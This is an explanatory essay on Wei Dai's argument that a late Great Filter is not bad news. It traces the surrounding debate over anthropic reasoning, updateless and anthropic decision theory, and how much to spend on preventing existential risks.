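# Wei Dai's "Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News" and anthropic reasoning for decisions

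## Why a late Great Filter looked like bad news, up to March 2010

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term in the 1990s. He reasoned that, since the sky looks empty, at least one step between lifeless chemistry and the settlement of galaxies must be very hard. If the hardest step comes before humanity's current stage, the filter is early and humanity is already past it. If it comes afterwards, the filter is late, and nearly every civilisation like humanity's fails to get through.

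Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both thought a late filter would be terrible news. In March 2010 Katja Grace, then an undergraduate in Australia, argued that a late filter is also more likely than an early one. She used anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a certain position. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in April 2010, on the discussion site LessWrong, that a late filter is no worse news than an early one. Much of the dispute is about how far answering one of three separate questions settles the others: where the filter probably lies, whether anyone should be glad or sorry to learn it, and what people should do about it.

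### The silence of space

Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that once interstellar travel is feasible, some of humanity's descendants should settle other star systems, because life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach and filling a new one takes only a few willing individuals. Within a million years or so, they could be spreading at close to the speed of light. Settlement on that scale would leave marks, such as asteroid belts turned into solar collectors or stars taken apart for their material. Astronomers see no such marks, and lifeless physics explains the planets, the nearby stars and the other galaxies very well. Hanson concluded that none of the billion trillion stars in the visible past has produced such an expansion.

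He described a path of nine stages: the right star system, a self-copying molecule, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and the colonisation explosion. Biologists have plausible accounts of the stages already passed, none of which makes those stages look especially improbable, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last one. These accounts cannot all be right, because the easier it was to get this far, the harder the rest must be.

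Hanson also gave a rough estimate of the filter's size. Suppose there are nine hard biological steps, and that life also needs a suitable planet and must avoid self-destruction soon after reaching the human stage. If one case in a hundred meets each of these eleven requirements, only one in 10^22 meets them all, which is enough to leave a universe of 10^21 stars empty. Even with the filter spread this evenly, humanity has only about one chance in a hundred of avoiding self-destruction.

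Life appeared early in Earth's history, but this doesn't show that it starts easily. Hanson's essay explained why with the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost every attempt fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the last three locks take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. The times in successful attempts therefore don't show how hard the hard steps are. Any planet whose inhabitants are asking about their origins is one of the successes, so life could have started quickly on Earth even if it almost never starts.

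Hanson guessed that most of the filter lay in biology, and so in the past, but he did not think it safe to rely on this. In a mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter* (Hanson 1996), he put humanity's chance of starting a colonisation wave, if the filter is late, at one in 10^20. He called this "a truly terrifying prospect" and wanted people to become obsessive about finding and avoiding disasters.

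A late filter need not kill anyone, however. Hanson counted a permanent ban on colonisation as a failure alongside self-destruction. The LessWrong post *Disambiguating Doom*, online by early April 2010, distinguished the cases more carefully. If space travel is impossible, that is a filter, but it still allows for a very large number of future people. A civilisation that truly prefers to turn inward is not visible from far away either, yet it has neither died out nor lost anything it values. An artificial intelligence that wiped out humanity and turned the galaxy into paperclips, by contrast, would not be part of the filter, because its works would be visible from far away. Concluding from a late filter that humanity is doomed therefore requires a further premise about what the filter consists of.

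### Why Bostrom hoped for a dead Mars

Bostrom (2008) supplied that premise in *Where Are They?* and concluded from it that he should hope for probes to find no trace of life on Mars: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could hardly be the improbable step, which would eliminate one of the best candidates for an early filter. Microbes would rule out only the stages up to simple cells, while fossils of many-celled organisms would rule out later stages too. A vertebrate skeleton would leave so little of the past in which the filter could lie that Bostrom called it potentially the worst news ever to appear on a front page. The argument requires the two origins to be independent. Hanson had already pointed out in 1996, when scientists reported possible traces of Martian cells, that nobody would have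 learned much if life had merely spread from one planet to the other.

Bostrom argued that a late filter has to stop virtually every civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes don't qualify, because some civilisations would get lucky and survive them. The fall of empires doesn't either, because a delay of a few thousand years is trivial beside the billions of years that older planets have had. His preferred candidate was some technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to existential disaster, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of a civilisation's potential. If such a technology exists, humanity has no reason to expect better luck than the rest. Even a barren Mars would not prove that the danger is past, because there could be one nearly impassable step behind humanity and another ahead.

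We still don't know whether Mars ever had life. NASA announced in September 2025 that a sample its Perseverance rover had taken from a rock called Cheyava Falls contained a potential biosignature, a trace that microbes could have left. Space Daily (2026) ranked it among the strongest yet found on Mars, but not as a detection of life. The rover has also found organic carbon lying on a rock. Inyama (2026) writes in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that either life or ordinary chemistry could have produced the carbon, and that only samples brought back to Earth can settle which.

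A Martian fossil would harm nobody, but it would be bad news in the way that a worrying test result is, as evidence about something already the case. Humanity's own existence shows that intelligent life can arise at least once, but Bostrom thought it was no evidence of how often it does. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence arose, whether that happens on many planets or on one in a million billion, so both hypotheses predict the same observation, provided the universe is big enough to contain a few such planets. Grace begins her argument by rejecting this step.

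### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The disagreement is about which of two rules to use. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, defines them roughly as follows in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reasons as if randomly selected from the observers of some chosen class within whichever world is actual. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer reasons as if randomly selected from all possible observers, across all possible worlds. SIA therefore gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers who could be oneself.

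*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book on anthropic reasoning, illustrates the difference with a coin toss. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and each man knows the set-up. What probability should a man in one of these rooms assign to tails?

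SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and he would find himself in a room either way. SIA gives tails 1/3, because two of the three positions he might occupy are in the heads world. The lights then come on and he sees that his beard is black. A black beard was certain on tails but only an even chance on heads, so the probability of tails rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA.

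That return to 1/2 is no accident. With SIA, once an observer has taken account of everything known about his or her position, the sizes of the total populations cancel out and a simple rule remains:

probability of a world ∝ its prior probability × the number of observers in it who are in exactly this position.

There is one black-bearded man in each world, so the odds stay where the coin put them.

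Under SSA, the black-bearded man favours the world with fewer people. By the same reasoning, the traditional doomsday argument holds that someone who finds themselves early in human history should suspect that not many more people will follow. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, judged the argument unpersuasive, and he came to favour SIA, which blocks it. Bostrom rejects SIA, though he allows that blocking the doomsday argument may be the best argument for it. Before March 2010, then, SIA was the more reassuring of the two rules.

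### Grace's three worlds

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used the reassuring rule to reach a worrying conclusion. In the post, published on her blog Meteuphoric on 23 March, she imagines three equally likely worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. The middle stage is humanity's, and the top stage is a civilisation that colonises space. The worlds differ only in where the filter falls. In each world, only one planet reaches the top stage, because success seems to be rare but is not known to be impossible.

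| Where the filter falls | Planets reaching the bottom, middle and top stages | Total population | Probability after weighting by population | Probability after learning that one is at the middle stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3/15 | 1/5 |
| Before intelligence | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 5/15 | 1/5 |
| Before space colonisation | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 7/15 | 3/5 |

Each planet that reaches a stage counts as one unit of population. Weighting the worlds by population changes the odds from equal to 3:5:7. But people know which stage they are at, and only the middle column of planets is at that stage, so the odds become 1:1:3. The probability of the late-filter world rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

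The result arises because far more civilisations reach the human stage under a late filter than under an early one, which stops nearly all of them before that point. If SIA is right, someone who knows only that their civilisation is at this stage should expect to be in a world where such civilisations are common. If they are common and we still see no sign of others, they usually fail later.

Grace used three planets for simplicity and noted that a realistic number would make the effect enormous. With n planets in each world and one survivor, the odds are 1:1:n, and the late filter has a probability of n/(n + 2). For a thousand planets that is 99.8 per cent. Someone who accepts SIA can still resist this conclusion by starting with a strong prior against late filters, but the prior odds against them have to be about n to 1. Such a prior is hard to justify, although it isn't absurd to think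 it very unlikely that a cause of failure would spare only one civilisation in a billion. A more direct response is to reject SIA. Grace's thesis later that year weakened this response by arguing that rival rules also point towards later filters, while others objected that SIA, taken to its conclusion, implies that one lives in a simulation.

### Hanson's alarm and Armstrong's objection

Hanson conceded at once in *Very Bad News* (2010), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He recalled that he had adopted SIA partly because it defeated the doomsday argument, and had later used it in explaining why time seems to have a direction. He now accepted that, given a Great Filter, SIA implied doom. He wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk, though he gave no figure. He was also far keener on improving refuges, places where some people could outlast a catastrophe. This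 practical conclusion also depends on the extra premise about what the filter is, because a refuge helps against a pandemic or a nuclear war but not if the obstacle is that starships cannot be built.

Armstrong at first saw no flaw in Grace's model, but he then posted a retraction on LessWrong with two complaints. One was that the model leaves out time. A civilisation that arose two thousand years after its galaxy formed and saw no aliens would have no reason to suspect a filter, since it would probably be the first, whereas one that arose after a trillion years and saw none would have overwhelming evidence of a filter. Humans know roughly how old the galaxy is, so, he argued, they should count only civilisations that reach the human level at about the present time, and applying SIA to those implies nothing directly about the future.

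He also complained that the outcome depends on the prior. He imagined sparse and crowded versions of an early-filter world and a late-filter world, with twice as many civilisations at the human level in each crowded version. If the priors are 2/30 for sparse-early, 1/30 for crowded-early, 18/30 for sparse-late and 9/30 for crowded-late, the prior probability of a late filter is 27/30, or 9/10. SIA doubles the weight of both crowded worlds, so the four weights become 2, 2, 18 and 18, and the probability of a late filter is 36/40, which is still 9/10. If the priors of the two early-filter worlds are swapped, SIA slightly raises the probability of an early filter, from 1/10 to 5/41.

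The arithmetic is right, but Grace answered that the example gets its result by giving the early-filter worlds more planets. An early filter stops many planets before the human stage, so an early-filter world has to be larger to have as many civilisations as a late-filter world. For worlds of any given size, SIA still favours the late filter. Suppose that early-filter and late-filter worlds both come in sizes of one, two and four planets, all equally likely, and that the early filter stops half the planets. The late-filter worlds then have seven civilisations in total and the early-filter worlds have three and a half, so the probability of a late filter rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She added that the same move would let someone ignore almost any evidence. For example, if a ball numbered 17 comes out of one of two urns, that favours the urn with only odd numbers over the urn with both odd and even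 numbers, unless one assumes that whoever drew from the mixed urn took twice as many balls.

Grace seems to have the better of this exchange. Nobody has offered a reason why the universe should contain more planets just because life on them is hard to start, and without such a link Armstrong's priors look contrived. On the question of timing, she replied that SIA need only show that civilisations are common now and were common before; if the earlier ones failed, the filter has presumably not moved. Armstrong countered with a universe in which life takes billions of years to get going everywhere, nothing filters it afterwards, and the galaxy is now full of civilisations at about the human level. SIA favours that universe too, even though it has no late filter. He granted that such a universe was very unlikely and guessed, without a calculation, that SIA would still raise the chance of doom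 slightly. His scenario needs a severe coincidence, because by Bostrom's figures self-copying probes could cross the galaxy in two to twenty million years. Out of billions of years of history, every civilisation in the galaxy would have to arrive within that window of the others.

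## Wei Dai's argument and the LessWrong replies, April 2010

Dai (2010) published *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* on LessWrong on 4 April, twelve days after Grace's post. He was responding to Hanson's alarm in *Very Bad News* and Bostrom's hope for a dead Mars, and he did not dispute Grace's arithmetic. He questioned the habit of asking what one should expect to happen to oneself and then treating the answer as good or bad news, and he had a decision theory that does not require it.

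### Choosing for every copy at once

Dai had doubted anthropic probabilities for years. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his February 2001 mailing-list message titled "no need for anthropic reasoning". In August 2009, he published his alternative, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

An ordinary decision-maker first updates their probabilities on what they have observed, discarding any world the observation rules out, and then picks the action with the best expected result in the remaining worlds. UDT skips this update. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation.

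Dai described the method for a computer program, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. S also has a list of possible worlds and treats each one as a larger program that may run S. For each candidate Y, S works out how all these worlds would go if it answered X with Y, weights the results by the worlds' prior probabilities, and returns the Y with the highest total. If a world runs S on the same input in two places, both return the same output, so S's choice determines both. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from later in 2010, summarizes this as "You're all your copies at once." The observations in X determine which places the choice affects, but they don't change the probability of any world.

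An example called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. Someone who reasons from that fact would only lose $100 by paying, so they refuse. A UDT agent instead compares the two policies across both outcomes of the toss. Paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. Most people would agree to the deal if Omega offered it before the toss, and a UDT agent acts as if it had already made every such commitment.

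UDT still allows learning. Dai gave the example of a program that predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Its best policy is to give red a probability equal to the proportion of remaining balls that are red, which is the same probability that ordinary updating gives. UDT differs from ordinary updating when an action in one world affects another, as through Omega's prediction, or when some worlds contain more copies of the decision-maker than others. Early-filter and late-filter worlds differ in how many copies they contain.

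Dai amended the theory in February 2010 because an agent following the original version chose its response to one observation at a time, and its responses could fail to coordinate. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and can then ask for $10 or $20, but it gets the money only if it would have asked for the same sum after the opposite result. An agent that chooses case by case can end up asking for $10, while one that chooses a whole policy at once always asks for $20.

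### Two games with Omega

*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* opens with two more games. In one, Omega will toss a fair coin, either a minute from now or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. You choose the time, but you make the choice four years and 364 days from now, and Omega acts on its prediction of what you will choose.

Today you should prefer the later toss. If V is the value of the next five years and F the value of everything after them, the later toss is worth V + F/2 and the earlier one V/2 + F/2. Your future self may prefer the earlier toss, because he or she is alive and so an early toss must have come up tails, while a late toss would bring an even chance of dying tomorrow. But if your future self reasons like this, Omega will foresee it and toss the coin in a minute's time, and you will have an even chance of losing the five years. Dai concluded that the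 future self should choose the late toss, as the present self would wish.

The other game moves the early date into the distant past. Omega shows you a button. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press the button, and tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega did nothing more. If it landed heads and Omega had predicted that you would press, Omega set the device to destroy the Earth just after you press. If it landed heads and Omega had predicted that you would not, Omega set the device to destroy the Earth at once.

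Let H be the value of human history so far and F the value of the future, and let Omega's prediction be correct.

| Your policy | Tails | Heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | H + F | H | H + F/2 |
| Don't press | H + F | 0 | H/2 + F/2 |

Pressing is better by H/2, however large F is. Dai needed to assume only that human history so far has had positive value. If Omega plays this game with a thousand planets whose inhabitants would all press, all thousand have a history and about five hundred also have a future. If none would press, only about five hundred planets have a history, and those same planets have a future. Similarly, early and late filters of equal strength leave the same number of survivors, but a late filter lets more civilisations live for a while first.

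Under UDT, it is a mistake to refuse to press on the grounds that the Earth is still here, because that reasoning leaves out the worlds in which people who wouldn't press never came to exist. Refusing is still very tempting, since it looks perfectly safe, while pressing carries an even chance of destruction.

One commenter objected that the game leaves nothing to decide. If the coin landed heads and the Earth still exists, a perfect predictor must have foreseen that you would press, so you will. Another reader asked, "Known to whom?", which seems to be the right answer, because the person at the button doesn't know that the coin landed heads, and if it landed tails the Earth would still exist whatever Omega had predicted. A different commenter thought the two games were not equivalent, since you can make a resolution years ahead in the first but nobody could have made one a million years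 ago. That would matter to someone who honours only promises actually made, but UDT was designed so that it makes no difference.

### Dai's two claims

Dai used the games to argue that if we would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to regard a late filter as worse news. He also meant them to explain why people feel otherwise. People rely on what he called subjective anticipation, expecting certain experiences to happen to themselves, and a late filter means anticipating doom. Because of the same habit, they would be tempted not to press the button. Seen from outside, he wrote, a universe with a late filter merely has somewhat more life in it.

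Dai also considered Hanson's proposal to put far more resources into preventing possible late filters, though he said this was not directly related to the games. The policy would help universes with late filters and harm those with only early ones, where the resources could have done other good. UDT tells us to choose for every copy of ourselves, meaning everyone with the same preferences, memories and sensory inputs, and such copies are more common where the filter is late. Dai therefore thought a utilitarian could justify the policy without using SIA.

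A simple example shows that the two methods agree. Suppose the two kinds of universe are equally likely beforehand, and a late-filter universe contains n copies of us for every one in an early-filter universe. Prevention costs every copy c and gives each copy in a late-filter universe a benefit b. The total gain is n(b − c) in the late-filter universe and −c in the other, so prevention is worthwhile if b is greater than c(n + 1)/n. The benefit must be more than twice the cost if n = 1, but only more than 1.001 times the cost if n = 1,000. Someone using SIA would give the late filter a probability of n/(n + 1) and multiply the benefit by that, which leads to the same threshold.

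In September 2009, Dai had applied this reasoning to one of Bostrom's puzzles. Physicists think two theories are equally likely, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them to skip the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is a trillion times more probable. UDT leaves the probabilities equal, but if the theory with more observers is true, a trillion times as many people save the cost of the experiment by skipping it. Whether to skip it then depends on how a tiny saving for a vast number of people, if that theory is true, compares with a disaster for a few, if the other is true. Dai concluded that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. His case for spending on late filters also depends on the ethical premise that benefits to separate copies add up.

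One reader thought the title contradicted this policy, since anything worth working to prevent is bad news. Dai replied that he meant only that a late filter is not bad news compared with an early one, and he wondered whether to change the title. His answer removes the contradiction, because a late disaster can be well worth preventing and still be better than an early one. In the button game, having no device is worth H + F, a late explosion H + F/2, and an early one H/2 + F/2. Another commenter made a similar point, that a powerful filter ahead is bad news because it is powerful, not because it is late.

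### When news is bad

Several commenters thought Dai had changed the subject. One of them, Tyrrell McAllister, offered a definition of bad news that he took to be Hanson's and Bostrom's. A piece of news is bad when your expected utility given the news and everything you already know is lower than your expected utility given only what you already know.

Here X includes the fact that humanity has reached its present stage, so the news cannot change H. If the only filter was early, the total is H + F, leaving other dangers aside. If a filter lies ahead and will destroy humanity with probability d, the total is H + (1 − d)F, which is dF less. Someone who already gave a late filter probability q has counted qdF of that loss, so learning for certain that the filter is late lowers their expected total by (1 − q)dF.

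This result and Dai's are both correct, as the comparison below shows. The first row is the button game with a probability of destruction d instead of one half.

| What is taken as known | Early filter | Late filter | Late compared with early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether humanity gets this far | (1 − d)(H + F) | H + (1 − d)F | Better by dH |
| Humanity has got this far | H + F | H + (1 − d)F | Worse by dF |

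A late filter has the same value in both rows, so the disagreement is entirely about the early filter. Dai gives it the same chance of destroying humanity as a late one, which makes the future equally risky either way and leaves only the past to compare. McAllister treats the past as settled, so an early filter can't destroy anything more and only the future matters.

A commenter illustrated the contrast with a disease that 99 per cent of people contract and that is thought to kill them by the age of 20. You are 25, so you conclude that you don't have it. Scientists then discover that it can kill as late as 30. This is good news for people in general, because most of them may live longer than anyone thought, but bad news for you, because you may have the disease after all.

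FAWS, another commenter, made the point with coin tosses. Other things being equal, we should prefer a late toss to an early one, but we should prefer an early toss that we know came up tails to a late one that could go either way. Dai asked why a rational agent would want to define bad news so that it could include learning that you had made a good decision. FAWS replied that finding a brain tumour is bad news, even though it shows that going to the doctor was an excellent decision.

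The button game seems to count against Dai here. Suppose he is right that you should press. When you realise that you are going to press, you learn that you have an even chance of dying in a moment, which is bad news by any normal standard. So the fact that we ought to choose something can't show that we should be content to learn of it. Decision theorists have long drawn a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. Causal decision theory evaluates acts by what they cause, whereas UDT evaluates whole policies, but both separate what is worth choosing from what is pleasant to discover.

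McAllister gave the example of a man who wakes up to learn that he bought a lottery ticket while drunk, and won. McAllister thought buying the ticket was a mistake but the win was good news. Dai disagreed that the win was good news. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so copies of the man lost in the vast majority of branches. The man can be glad only if he has stopped caring about those copies, which Dai thought irrational because it makes his preferences inconsistent over time.

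McAllister granted that one should care about all the branches, but pointed out that some facts hold in nearly all of them. Learning such a fact can change one's estimate of how the branches fare overall, so it can be good or bad news even to someone who cares about every copy equally. The filter's position looks like such a fact, because a technology that reliably destroys the civilisations that discover it would presumably do so in almost every branch.

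### Hanson's answer and Dai's concession

Hanson agreed that late filters are good from what he called a "God-view". But he thought that news that the biggest filters lie ahead was surely discouraging, though useful, to people who already know they have passed the earlier ones. Dai asked whether it was rational to be discouraged, and suggested that people would be less so if they adopted the God-view. Hanson described himself as "stuck in ordinary decision theory, with less than universal values". He wanted information that would help him and his descendants, given what he already knew. He might have preferred late filters before the universe began, but he thought this had little bearing on what he would now call bad news.

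His reply has two parts, and the part about values matters more than it may seem to. Someone could accept McAllister's definition, and know that humanity has got this far, but care about all civilisations equally. In Grace's model, one planet in each world goes on to colonise space wherever the filter lies, and a late filter lets more planets reach the human stage. If life at that stage is worth living, the late-filter world is better overall, and this person should welcome the news. Hanson's discouragement depends on caring more about humanity's prospects than about everyone's. That preference is not unusual, and nothing in Dai's post shows it to be irrational. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, answered that UDT is the correct way to decide whatever one's values are. Even if Nesov is right about how Hanson should make choices, that doesn't give Hanson a reason to be cheerful.

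Roko, another contributor, raised a problem for the claim about spending. He suggested that the filter's position might follow from logic alone, through complicated facts about how life forms and how technology develops, so that early filters could be impossible and late ones certain. He asked in what sense we would then exist in both kinds of universe. We would not, and Dai's statement that we are acting in both would be false. A weaker version of the argument may survive. *Towards a New Decision Theory* lets an agent assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, so the agent could still weigh the two possibilities and count how many copies of itself each would contain. But Dai had listed the handling of such uncertainty as an open problem, and LessWrong still describes it as lacking a proper formal theory.

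Another objection was that Dai had considered only early and late filters, when there might be no Great Filter at all. He replied that he had adopted Hanson and Bostrom's assumption that a filter exists to focus on another part of their reasoning.

The reader who influenced Dai most asked whether there was any reason, apart from people's obsession with subjective anticipation, to call a late filter good or bad news once its implications for policy were clear. Dai said he should have tried to answer this before writing the post, and admitted that without an answer his claim "may just reflect confusion about the purpose of calling something 'bad news'". He also told Hanson that he might very well be wrong, though he still thought ordinary decision theory had obvious flaws.

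The commenter cousin_it suggested that hope and dread evolved to make people struggle to influence uncertain, high-stakes events. Roko thought that people stripped of subjective anticipation might lose many of their preferences too. Dai replied that people can at least learn to care about it less. Another commenter, prase, asked whether anyone would really celebrate learning that a filter that wipes out 90 per cent of species, and that humanity seemed to have passed, was due in the next fifty years. Nick Tarleton replied that emotions are not preferences, so someone could prefer a world with late filters and still be horrified to find one coming. On this view, Dai's ranking of the two kinds of world can stand, and Hanson can still be dismayed. The case for spending is unaffected because it depends only on the costs, the benefits and the number of copies.

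## Later replies on how to decide, 2010 to 2017

After the April 2010 discussion, Dai was confident about which filter to choose but less sure about how to feel. Most later replies concern the choice, and some can be used to work out how much a civilisation should spend on prevention.

### Choosing the late filter and being sad about it

Benja Fallenstein, a LessWrong contributor, replied to Dai on 11 April 2010, a week after his post. Fallenstein thought the only good reason to choose as UDT recommends is that you would have wanted to commit to that choice beforehand. Nobody in Dai's button game ever had the chance to make that commitment.

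Fallenstein later restated the point with a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin that has one chance in a thousand of landing heads, and it lands heads. Omega asks you whether it should save humanity or destroy it. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have saved humanity only if it predicted that you would answer "destroy" after heads. Someone who expects to play this game tomorrow should commit today to answering "destroy", because humanity then survives with a probability of 999 in 1,000. But suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago, and tails would have turned Alpha Centauri purple. Everyone has always known that the star isn't purple, so nobody has ever had a reason to make the commitment. In 2010, Fallenstein thought you should simply ask Omega to save humanity.

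Fallenstein gave up that view in February 2014 after thinking about what they called l-zombies ("logical philosophical zombies"), people who could have existed but never do. A computer program could reproduce all of an l-zombie's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", but nobody ever runs it, so nobody has the thoughts.

In the button game, you are an l-zombie if the coin landed heads and you are the kind of person who wouldn't press, because Omega predicted your choice and destroyed the Earth long before your birth. (Omega must have made the prediction without simulating you in detail, or you would have existed in the simulation.) Normally it's safe to reason "I exist, so the Earth survived", because everyone who really has this thought is right, and the l-zombies who would be wrong have no effect on anything. In this game, their choices do have an effect, because Omega acts on its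 prediction of them. You and the l-zombie would reason exactly the same way, so you can't rely on the thought unless the l-zombie does too. If you both rely on it, you both refuse to press, and the Earth loses its whole human history whenever the coin lands heads.

Fallenstein doubted that l-zombies exist, because the universe is probably big enough to contain every possible human brain somewhere. But *SUDT*, a post Fallenstein wrote soon afterwards to set out a simple version of UDT, argues that the case for UDT is even stronger without them, because the person deciding then really exists in both kinds of world.

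So Fallenstein came to agree with Dai that we should choose a late filter over an early one, but still thought that we should be sad about it. In the game with the purple star, anyone who really answers "destroy" is in the world where humanity is about to die. In the world that their policy saves, nobody is asked the question, so nobody there can feel cheerful about the answer. The button game is similar but less grim. Anyone who really holds the button already has the history that pressing protects, so pressing gives them only an even chance of dying. In 2010, Tarleton had pointed out that emotions are not preferences. Fallenstein's argument explains why the two differ here: the policy benefits people in a different position from those who have to carry it out.

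### Should unreal worlds count?

Fallenstein had another reason for preferring UDT. Suppose that Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that does nothing except hurt you. Omega does this only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. If you take being handed the button as evidence, you may reason that pressing would make it almost certain that humanity has flourished, and so you should press. But humanity's fate doesn't depend on your choice. Under UDT, you compare the two policies, see that humanity does equally well under both, and don't press.

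This example is weaker than it looks, because the bad advice comes from treating your own choice as evidence about humanity's fate. A causal decision theorist, who considers only what pressing the button would cause, can take into account that they received it and still refuse to press it.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a more recent critic of UDT, defends something close to Fallenstein's original view. He uses the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you today and you tomorrow as separate decision-makers. If today's self can bind tomorrow's, it may be wise to do so, and tomorrow's self then has nothing to decide. But merely intending something today doesn't oblige tomorrow's self to do it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. In some anthropic problems, no earlier self existed who could have wanted the commitment.

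DiGiovanni adds in a longer essay, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, that the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". On this view, you should pay in counterfactual mugging if you had the chance to commit beforehand, but not if you were born into the problem. By the same reasoning, you shouldn't press Dai's button. DiGiovanni accepts that he can't refute someone who holds as a basic principle that decisions should be the best ones from the earlier standpoint.

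The disagreement is partly about values. A reader of *SUDT* suggested someone might care only about worlds they actually live in. Fallenstein answered that UDT takes people's values as given, so under UDT such a person should ignore the other worlds. Fallenstein didn't share those values, and would still care about the real world even as an l-zombie. Dai was less confident by then, and wrote in the same discussion that he was "not totally sure" UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because it doesn't seem to fit selfish people. Each copy of a selfish person cares more about itself than about the other, but two copies of a UDT agent care equally about both.

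These doubts weaken the button game much more than they weaken Dai's argument about spending. Refusing to press is a mistake only if worlds that you know are not actual still count. When we decide how much to spend on prevention, we don't know whether the filter is early or late, and real people at our stage exist in either case. The argument about spending instead assumes that we should take account of everyone who makes the same choice as we do.

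### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong built a theory around that assumption, anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT. He illustrates it with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3 when she wakes. Armstrong asks instead how much she should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails.

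Let the price be x. If she adds up the results for all her wakings, the policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she averages over her wakings, the policy is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

so she should pay no more than 1/2. In the first calculation she acts like someone who uses SIA, and in the second like someone who uses SSA. The coin has a probability of 1/2 in both, and only her values have changed.

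She makes the same choice at both wakings because she is in the same state of mind each time. For people who are not identical, Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of choices two people can make, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if believing it leads both people to act in a way that makes it true. Someone who follows ADT accepts such a linking with anyone else who would do the same, then picks the best policy using ordinary probabilities. Altruists and egoists are not linked this way, because they would choose differently even if both believed they would choose alike. The theory is incomplete where people who differ could gain by cooperating but disagree about how to share the gains.

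Armstrong also uses ADT to explain the doomsday argument. Suppose that 1,000 people will ever live if humanity survives a danger and 100 if it doesn't, and that survival has a probability of 1/2. An average utilitarian can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. The survival coupon adds ½ × 1/1,000 = 0.0005 to average wellbeing. The coin coupon adds ½ × (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1/100) = 0.00275, over five times as much. The average utilitarian therefore bets on the coin, as if survival were unlikely, but does so because a pound raises the average more in a small population.

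### What prevention is worth

In 2015, Armstrong applied ADT to Grace's argument. Early and late filters are equally likely beforehand. If the filter is early, ours is the only civilisation at our stage. If it is late, there are Ω of them. Each can pay a cost C to escape any late filter, and survival is worth B to each. Let p be the chance that a late filter destroys a civilisation that hasn't paid. (Armstrong introduced p as the chance of getting through, but his formulas need it to be the chance of being caught.)

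Someone who cares only about their own civilisation pays C for certain, and has a p/2 chance of gaining B from it. They should pay if

C < Bp/2.

For a total utilitarian whose choice is linked with those of the other civilisations, the sum is the same as in Dai's argument for spending, with Ω civilisations in place of n copies and an average benefit of Bp. The total utilitarian should pay if

C < BpΩ/(Ω + 1).

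If B = 100, p = 0.9 and Ω = 9, the limits are 45 and 81. The second limit again matches SIA's, but the probability of a late filter is still 1/2. The extra willingness to pay comes from caring about nine civilisations instead of one. Armstrong pointed out that the same thing happens with a simple bet on where the filter lies, even if nobody can do anything about the filter. A total utilitarian would rather bet on a late filter, because many others will win the same bet if it pays off.

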